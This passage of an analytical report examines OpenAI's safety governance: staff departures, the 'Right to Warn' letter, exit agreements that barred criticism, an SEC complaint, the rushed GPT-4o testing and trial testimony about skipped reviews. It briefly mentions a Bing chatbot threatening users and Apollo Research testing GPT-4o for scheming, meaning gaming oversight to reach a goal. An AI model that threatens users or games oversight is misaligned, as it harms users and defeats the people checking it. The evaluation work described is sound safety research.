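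Some of its projects went to the Mission Alignment team, led by Josh Achiam. Platformer reported that Altman had announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September, the day Murati and two senior researchers said they were leaving. According to Data Phoenix, the team was to promote OpenAI's mission and help keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. This overlapped with Brundage's work, but it was not the same as judging whether OpenAI was ready for AGI.

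OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment after less than a year and a half, and Achiam became chief futurist, studying how the world would change in response to AI. By mid-August, he and Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had both left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The projects that Brundage handed over in 2024 had therefore lost their second team within 18 months.

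### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Leike's resignation, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits a person had already earned.
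2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

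The fourth goes furthest. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to raise their concerns publicly.

Of the letter's 13 signatories, seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. The leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

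The letter mainly argues that AI companies know far more about their models' risks than outsiders do, and that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protections offer limited help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter does not accuse any company of a particular lapse or say that safety practice had become worse.

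This is weak evidence of loosening, but it does show how the signatories saw conditions before the policy change. Biden's executive order was in force when the letter appeared, yet they still described companies' obligations to share information with governments as weak and said companies had no such obligations to civil society.

### What the resignations can show

Departures are worth taking seriously because, as Brundage points out, frontier AI is subject to little regulation, so many decisions depend on the people inside the company. After the May resignations, Lawfare suggested that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic AI risk seriously. That may be right, but the resignations alone cannot establish it.

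People who leave are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay. Krueger's farewell note mentioned colleagues who were still working on policy and on the Preparedness Framework, and some of them may have thought OpenAI's approach was sound. Their silence is only weak evidence of approval, since criticising an employer in public can be risky. Exit contracts also discouraged people from speaking after they left, so the public record may overrepresent critics and still omit some criticism.

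Several people who left joined or founded competitors, which might give them an interest in making OpenAI look careless. Of the three best-known examples, only Leike criticized the company. Sutskever praised it when he left, and Schulman said its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Schulman's statement counts against the view that OpenAI had abandoned alignment, because he had been responsible for much of that research, though some of it may have been courtesy. Fortune (2025) reported that he left Anthropic after about six months to join Murati's start-up, which suggests that he had several motives for leaving OpenAI.

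Saunders and Kokotajlo, two of the harshest critics, are harder to dismiss as supporters of a rival because they campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on OpenAI and other large developers.

A more serious difficulty is that many of the best-known complaints are forecasts. Kokotajlo lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Saunders said he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). He told the Senate it was plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, and doubted that OpenAI would be ready (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). A researcher who came to expect AGI sooner could start to doubt that the company would be ready even if its safety practice had stayed the same.

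Other complaints concern conduct. Saunders testified that, for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal GPT-4 and other advanced systems. He and Kokotajlo also wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, violating its own safety procedures, and supplied the technology behind a Bing chatbot that threatened users. These claims are more useful because someone with access to the records could check them.

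The former employees' claims provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's safety practices declined during 2024, because they mostly concern earlier events. The Bing episode happened in February 2023, and GPT-4's general release followed in March. Saunders left in February 2024, so he has no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's security after that. Kokotajlo said that his concerns about the company's culture began before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. If the claims are true, OpenAI was less careful before 2024 than it had seemed.

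The critics broadly agree. Marcus spoke to three people who had left since November 2023, and all described broken promises and a loss of faith in Altman and in the company's commitment to safety. Only one of them, Saunders, spoke on the record. He and Kokotajlo also wrote and signed letters together, so their accounts are not fully independent. Krueger's account is more independent, at least about her decision to leave, which she made before she knew about the other May resignations.

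Speaking out also cost some of them money. Kokotajlo said he had given up money equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise OpenAI. This is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right about the company, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Those who left agreed most persuasively about publishing. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was acceptable. Brundage, who was on much better terms with OpenAI and had helped write its publication policies, said the constraints "have become too much" for him. Both men described a change in the company's conduct, so their accounts are better evidence of loosening than statements about a general loss of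 trust. But Brundage accepted that a company needs some limits, and attributed part of the problem to the scrutiny that came with OpenAI's higher profile.

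## Exit agreements that barred criticism

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI usually had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing ownership units they had already earned. They also had to keep the promise secret. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, Piper (2024) revealed the arrangement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a report for the news site Vox. A second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, followed on 22 May.

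### How the agreements worked

Employees of start-ups such as OpenAI often receive most of their expected pay as equity, according to Vox. The equity vests over time, and employees assume that vested equity is theirs. But the paperwork that people signed on joining OpenAI said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity, including any that had vested. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims against the employer, so a new employee who noticed the line could easily have taken it for a formality.

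The document that OpenAI sent to departing employees went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post by two writers who tried to identify which former employees had signed, quotes the main clauses. One barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A derogatory statement can be true, so an accurate account of poor safety testing might have breached this clause. The ban had no end date. Another clause required signers to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", and a third made anyone who broke these promises liable for all damages OpenAI might incur.

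Companies that want a departing employee to stay silent usually pay for it, for example with severance. OpenAI offered these employees only the equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the underlying rule allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect their equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

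One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional sales that a private company arranges, and former employees have little chance of selling their units without them. By excluding him from these sales, OpenAI could make his units almost worthless to him and still say it had never taken anyone's equity.

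Both threats relied on the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's employee equity. Under these documents, anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days lost their units, and the company could choose who sold in a tender offer. The company could also, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it had dismissed.

A court probably would not have enforced all of this. In the discussion below *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who had signed wrote that lawyers later advised that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had also ruled against severance agreements that combined non-disparagement with secrecy, although its reasoning concerned collective bargaining and might not have covered every OpenAI employee. But someone with a week to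 decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake could have challenged the agreement only by risking that money.

### Who signed the documents, and what Altman knew

Altman apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox reported whose names were on those documents.

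| Document | What it did | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Told leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Imposed lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Gave OpenAI power to cancel units and block their sale | Altman |

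Altman's name appears three times on the signature page of the incorporation documents. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

Altman may have signed the documents without reading these clauses. Chief executives sign long documents that their lawyers have prepared, and someone who understood how bad these terms would look might have been reluctant to sign them. But the documents governed a large part of his employees' pay, and the power to cancel vested units was unusual enough that a lawyer would have had good reason to point it out. Altman either knew about the power or approved it without finding out what it was.

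Kwon's position is harder to explain, because the separation letter stated the threat plainly in one sentence. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, he said that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that the delay was his fault. That would date the discovery to about April 2024. Yet exit papers dated as late as 29 April still included the lifelong ban, and OpenAI announced a correction only after Piper's first report.

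### The reversal

OpenAI changed its position within a week. On 17 May, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

By 22 May, OpenAI had also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The next day it told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). If that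 is right, even Kokotajlo, who believed he had given up his equity by refusing to sign, had not lost it.

OpenAI is not known to have carried out the threat, but the threat could still have been effective. If nearly all departing employees sign and keep quiet, a company has no need to cancel their equity.

The terms of the release also varied. Some former employees received an email saying that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. OpenAI released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One recipient pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email from the company was unclear. Another realised that the secrecy clause might still apply, in which case announcing the release would breach it, and wrote to OpenAI for permission to mention the release.

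This may help to explain why so few people spoke up at first. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but initially found only five who had publicly reported being released. It suggested that OpenAI had released only some of them. Piper disagreed in the discussion. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the reversal all later told her that they had been released, and many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. OpenAI did not always contact those who had signed earlier, but in every case she knew of they could get a release by asking. Her account is more convincing than an inference from silence, particularly as most people have little reason to announce that they may now criticise a former employer.

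The company was slower to give up control over equity sales. When Vox asked whether it would exclude people from tender offers, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That covers someone who joins a competitor, but not necessarily someone who refuses to sign a document. The five senators who asked about the computing pledge in July also asked OpenAI to remove any terms that could penalise critics. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, gave exclusion from tender offers as an example. OpenAI's reply repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not answer their request.

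OpenAI's reply to US lawmakers was clearer on non-disparagement agreements. The company pledged not to enforce them unless they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman added on 1 August that OpenAI had "voided" both the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

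A separate dispute concerned whether OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from talking to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency. The rule can apply even to a contract that the company never enforces.

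Their lawyer, Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said that the complaint asked for an investigation of the agreements and of any misconduct that they might have discouraged employees from disclosing. He followed it on 1 July with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, which became public on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

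- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations;
- employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The second allegation is probably the most serious for AI safety, because a company that must approve a report to the authorities learns who is making it and can refuse. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. They argued that the SEC should act despite OpenAI's reforms, since in 2015 it had penalised the engineering company KBR over a similar confidentiality statement even though KBR agreed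 to correct it. They also cited Biden's Executive Order 14110 in support of their request. The whistleblowers were therefore asking the Biden administration to enforce an existing rule against contracts that OpenAI had used throughout Biden's term.

OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Its contracts could still have contradicted that policy, and the only way to know is to read them.

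Staff for Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, requested records from OpenAI on 19 and 29 July, and he wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. That number would have helped to show whether the alleged consent rule operated in practice. His spokesperson said OpenAI had not supplied the documents when the letter went out. A week later two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent their own letter about whistleblower protection and conflicts of interest, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

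The allegations remain untested, and no SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reported that the agency would not confirm that it had received a complaint, so it may have investigated and closed the case, or never opened one.

The SEC continued to enforce the rule behind the complaint after Trump took office. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker under Rule 21F-17(a) for separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Senator Grassley also kept pursuing the issue. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites his letter to OpenAI as background to a bill he was promoting in 2025.

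### Anthropic's agreements

At least one other developer besides OpenAI used such terms. In mid-2024, a contributor to an online AI safety forum claimed, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The contributor knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

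One former OpenAI employee, who left in June 2023, said they had never been offered an exit agreement that barred criticism, and several current employees said they were not bound by one. The current employees' statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because people at OpenAI often learned of the terms only when they resigned.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then largely confirmed the claim. He said that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had decided that the terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this, and promised that Anthropic would not enforce the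 terms against people who raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's version was milder because departing employees who refused to sign gave up new severance money, while those leaving OpenAI stood to lose pay they had already earned. Once signed, though, both companies' agreements similarly limited what outsiders could learn about safety practices. Anthropic had presented itself as the more careful company, but it too began removing the clauses only after Piper exposed OpenAI's.

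### When the practice began, and what it hid

The ban on criticism is older than the threat to equity, which Kwon dated to 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the ban to at least 2017, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit. One person employed there that year recalled an exit agreement that did not threaten equity, because employees had none. OpenAI therefore made the terms harsher in 2019, and it again gave itself broad powers over employees' units in the April 2023 documents. In 2024, the year the public learned of these terms, OpenAI withdrew most of them, so its practice on this issue improved.

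Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell before then whether a former employee who did not criticise OpenAI's safety work was satisfied with it or had signed away the right to complain. Some of the people who may have signed had moved to senior jobs at the US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. Officials in such posts seldom criticise companies publicly, but the agreements could have given them an undisclosed conflict of interest.

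A hypothetical example shows how much the clauses could distort a count of public complaints. Suppose ten people with serious safety concerns leave a company every six months, and one in ten speaks publicly while the clauses apply. The company then releases everyone from the clauses, and the proportion rises to four in ten. Over the next six months, four of the ten people who leave complain publicly, and so do eight of 20 earlier leavers who had kept quiet. Public complaints have risen from one to twelve, although the company's safety practice has not changed.

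The effect was probably smaller, at least at first. Leike published his criticism six days before OpenAI wrote to former staff to release them from their agreements. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and Krueger and O'Keefe were not bound by an agreement either. The release therefore cannot explain the first wave of complaints in May. It could explain more of what followed, including some of the signatures on the "Right to Warn" letter, published in June, 12 days after OpenAI's message. The contracts also became a new source of complaint. Saunders told Business Insider that the agreements and Aschenbrenner's dismissal had led to the letter's four principles.

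One former employee who signed such an agreement, now at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the agreement did not bar reasonable, factual criticism. In their experience, three other things did more to keep researchers quiet. Ordinary confidentiality agreements barred any criticism based on what researchers had seen inside a company. AI companies could retaliate informally, for instance by becoming less willing to collaborate. Many researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts.

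OpenAI's reversal left those restraints in place. When the "Right to Warn" signatories went public, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little detail in their specific charges and suggested that the agreements they had signed might be the reason. After May 2024, a former employee could call OpenAI careless but might still have been unable to describe the test or meeting that showed it.

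Piper wrote that the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever, so his friendly farewell and later silence are poor evidence that he approved of OpenAI's safety work. She thought it probably also covered the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. They know better than almost anyone how carefully OpenAI worked before ChatGPT, but they now run a competitor and may still be bound by a promise not to criticise OpenAI. A court can compel testimony despite such a promise, which is one reason to give weight to what former OpenAI executives have since said under oath.

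## Launch decisions: the GPT-4o test week and sworn accounts of review

A safety review protects the public only if a bad result can delay a launch. Outsiders rarely learn whether it could have, because companies test their models and argue about the results in private. Two sets of accounts give some idea of what happened at OpenAI. In July 2024, insiders described the testing of GPT-4o to the Washington Post. In spring 2026, former executives, directors and staff testified about earlier launches in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

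### One week of tests

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to the Post's report, republished by the Sun Journal, the model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May. The testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

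Before the tests started, OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party in San Francisco. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a fuller account. He realised time would be tight, and in April he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team started dry runs so that it could begin testing as soon as it had the final model. It scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new panel that receives a scorecard of risks and advises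 OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse the results.

Because of the fallback plan, OpenAI could expect to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, so the early party invitations don't show that its leaders would have ignored a bad result. But the plan didn't protect against dangers that took testers more than a week to find, because OpenAI would already have launched the newer version.

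The short notice given to the Safety Advisory Group is more worrying. The group's job was to interpret the results, and even a complete set is less useful to people who have no time to question it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, to comply with its White House commitments, and had withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said that one week was enough to complete the tests and that his team had the full support of top executives. He also conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its whole approach. Held said the company would allow more time in future.

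The features held back from the launch lend some support to OpenAI's account. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that OpenAI had delayed the model's voice function until the autumn because of continuing safety tests, although many users had expected it at launch. Voice was the part of GPT-4o that differed most from earlier models, so OpenAI did slow down where the risks were newest.

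The Biden administration's public response was mild. A White House spokeswoman told the Post that the president expected leading companies to meet their commitments on independent testing and transparency. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, said outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own policies faithfully. Biden's executive order, then still in force, set no minimum testing time.

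### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after it announced the model. In the meantime, people could use GPT-4o but could not read this account of how OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI had released GPT-4's system card with the model in March 2023, so its practice had become worse on this point. The delay probably did not break a promise, because the White House commitment to publish such reports set no deadline. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI presents the card as consistent with that commitment.

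The Safety Advisory Group recommended the following ratings for GPT-4o in the framework's four categories, before any safeguards.

| Risk | Rating | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking exercise, the model solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | 69% on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting |
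| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Its political texts beat human-written ones in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall |
| Autonomy | Low | No success in 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources |

The overall rating is the highest of the four ratings, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall, the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed itself to release a model.

This scorecard does not establish what OpenAI's leaders knew on 13 May. The company wrote that it had run evaluations throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". That sweep was probably the week that the Post described. If so, the week followed earlier testing, which helps OpenAI's case. More than 100 external red-teamers also worked on versions of the model, starting in early March, about ten weeks before the launch. Their work continued until late June, six weeks after the text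 version became public, though the later phases concentrated on voice.

OpenAI did not date the individual evaluations. One, which tested whether the model's voice could shift people's political opinions, involved a survey of more than 3,800 people and a follow-up a week later, so it could hardly have fit into the test week. There was nothing wrong with running it later, since OpenAI had not yet released the voice function, but the August scorecard may include results that the advisers did not have in May.

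Two outside organisations assessed GPT-4o only after the text version was public, too late to affect the decision to launch the model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gave it 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which it defines as gaming oversight to achieve a goal. It concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

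### Rushed, inadequate or dangerous?

The evidence that OpenAI rushed the tests is strong. Three people told the Post that it did, the preparedness team's representative agreed that the timing was squeezed, and the company promised to allow more time in future.

It is less clear whether the tests were inadequate. The people who complained to the Post did not name an evaluation that OpenAI had skipped, and the article does not identify a written rule that the company broke. Some of the testing was fairly demanding. For the biology tests, OpenAI trained a special version of GPT-4o to answer dangerous questions directly, so that refusals could not hide the information it could provide. But the advisers had little time, and METR and Apollo had no chance to find a problem before the public had the model.

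The Decoder suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers thought fears about current AI were exaggerated. The managers may also have been confident because GPT-4o was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, at English text and code, which made a large jump in dangerous abilities unlikely. One week of testing may well have been enough for a model so close to its predecessor, but it would be a poor precedent for a much more capable one.

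There is little evidence that GPT-4o posed the catastrophic risks covered by the framework, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. Even the employees dismayed by the process expected the model to pass, according to the Post. Later outside assessments found nothing to contradict them.

The four categories did not cover every kind of harm. Low scores for hacking and autonomy, for example, do not show whether users will come to rely on the model emotionally. During early testing, OpenAI saw people write to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, in messages such as "This is our last day together." The company called these cases apparently benign but said that emotional reliance needed more study.

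A rushed test can increase risk even if the model turns out to be safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new model in 50 is dangerous, that a full evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models and a hurried one catches 60%, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous after the full evaluation and about a 0.8% chance after the hurried one. More than 99% of the models that pass would be safe either way, but the company would accept about four times the risk by hurrying. That the model was fine is therefore only a partial answer to the employees' complaint.

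It is harder to say whether the test week was a step backward, because the Post does not report how long testers had with earlier models, and OpenAI had not launched anything of this size under the same framework before. William Saunders said in a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left OpenAI three months before the launch, so if he was right, the problem began before the test week.

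### GPT-4 in India

Before the Preparedness Framework existed, OpenAI already had a process for reviewing releases through the Deployment Safety Board, a panel it shared with Microsoft, its main investor and partner. Microsoft wrote in a policy document that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Microsoft also wrote that they had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the document as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* and dates it to 26 October 2023.

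By then, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval. The test was under way by 23 November 2022, when a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune reported the complaint in February 2023, after a new version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had alarmed users elsewhere with similar replies.

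The allegation about the safety board emerged in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. In the article, which the NZ Herald carried, he said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely.

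Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it. Platformer called the claim Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted the denial, so readers had some reason to discount the claim.

Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but its central claim was correct.

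Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the same incident at Musk's trial in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model presented a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because she wanted processes that people would follow reliably as models became more powerful.

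OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. Microsoft ran the test, and Madhyamam says that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it and that Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders. If so, the incident mainly shows that one partner could ignore a joint review board. OpenAI would still have to answer Kokotajlo's complaint that the board failed to act once it knew.

OpenAI's nonprofit directors heard about the test informally, when someone told one of them, Tasha McCauley, after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists this silence among the reasons the directors came to distrust him. However, Madhyamam's account leaves some doubt about whether Altman knew of the test.

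Another incident that winter is harder to attribute to Microsoft. According to Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors could not oversee safety reviews unless they could rely on what the chief executive told them about the results.

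### What witnesses told the court

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

On 6 May the court watched a video deposition by Murati. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

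The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to the New Yorker investigation cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. That places the conversation in 2023, before the board dismissed Altman in November.

It is uncertain whether GPT-4 Turbo missed its review. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, while questioning an expert witness, assumed Altman had released the model without one. But TokenFeed, in a short item on the testimony, says Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway. TokenFeed is a weak source for such an important detail, though a premise in a lawyer's question is no better. If Murati did send the model for review, Altman's statement did not affect its testing, but only because a senior executive had checked what he told her.

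Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers. Murati could say firsthand that the two accounts differed, but she could not know what Altman believed when he spoke to her. The New Yorker quotes a message in which Kwon told her he was "confused where sam got that impression". The message is useful evidence because Kwon wrote it years before the trial, but it is consistent with both a misunderstanding and a lie. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

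McCauley and Campbell gave evidence on 7 May, McCauley in a recorded deposition. McCauley had sat on the nonprofit's board for five years from November 2018. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors' concerns included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and growing doubts that the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the company.

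McCauley's testimony is relevant to safety reviews because the directors depended on the company's leaders for information about those reviews. But it concerns her time on the board, so it is not evidence of what happened in 2024.

Campbell's evidence extended further into 2024. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products while she worked there, and that she had worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. These impressions of a trend are harder to check than the India incident.

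Molo's expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who charged $1,500 an hour. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying none was needed, even if the model proved safe. Schizer assumed Molo's version of events was true, so his opinion is not evidence that the events happened. But he has a point about governance, since a board that accepts a skipped review whenever the model turns out fine has no working review process.

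The table puts these incidents and the GPT-4o tests in the order in which they happened.

| When it happened | What happened | Main account |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval | Kokotajlo, June 2024; Campbell, May 2026 |
| Winter 2022 | Altman tells directors that the safety board approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | Hagey, 2025 |
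| 2023 | Altman wrongly tells Murati that lawyers have exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati, May 2026 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI squeezes GPT-4o's final evaluations into one week | Washington Post, July 2024 |

The GPT-4o launch was the only one of these incidents in 2024, and it looks like a less serious failure of review than the first. Microsoft gave people in India a model that the safety board had not approved, whereas the Safety Advisory Group did assess GPT-4o, though hastily. The comparison is rough because Microsoft was responsible for the India launch and OpenAI for GPT-4o, and the two panels were different. Still, these cases suggest that OpenAI's launch reviews were less reliable before 2024 than outsiders knew, and they do not show the reviews getting worse during that year.

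### How much weight the testimony deserves

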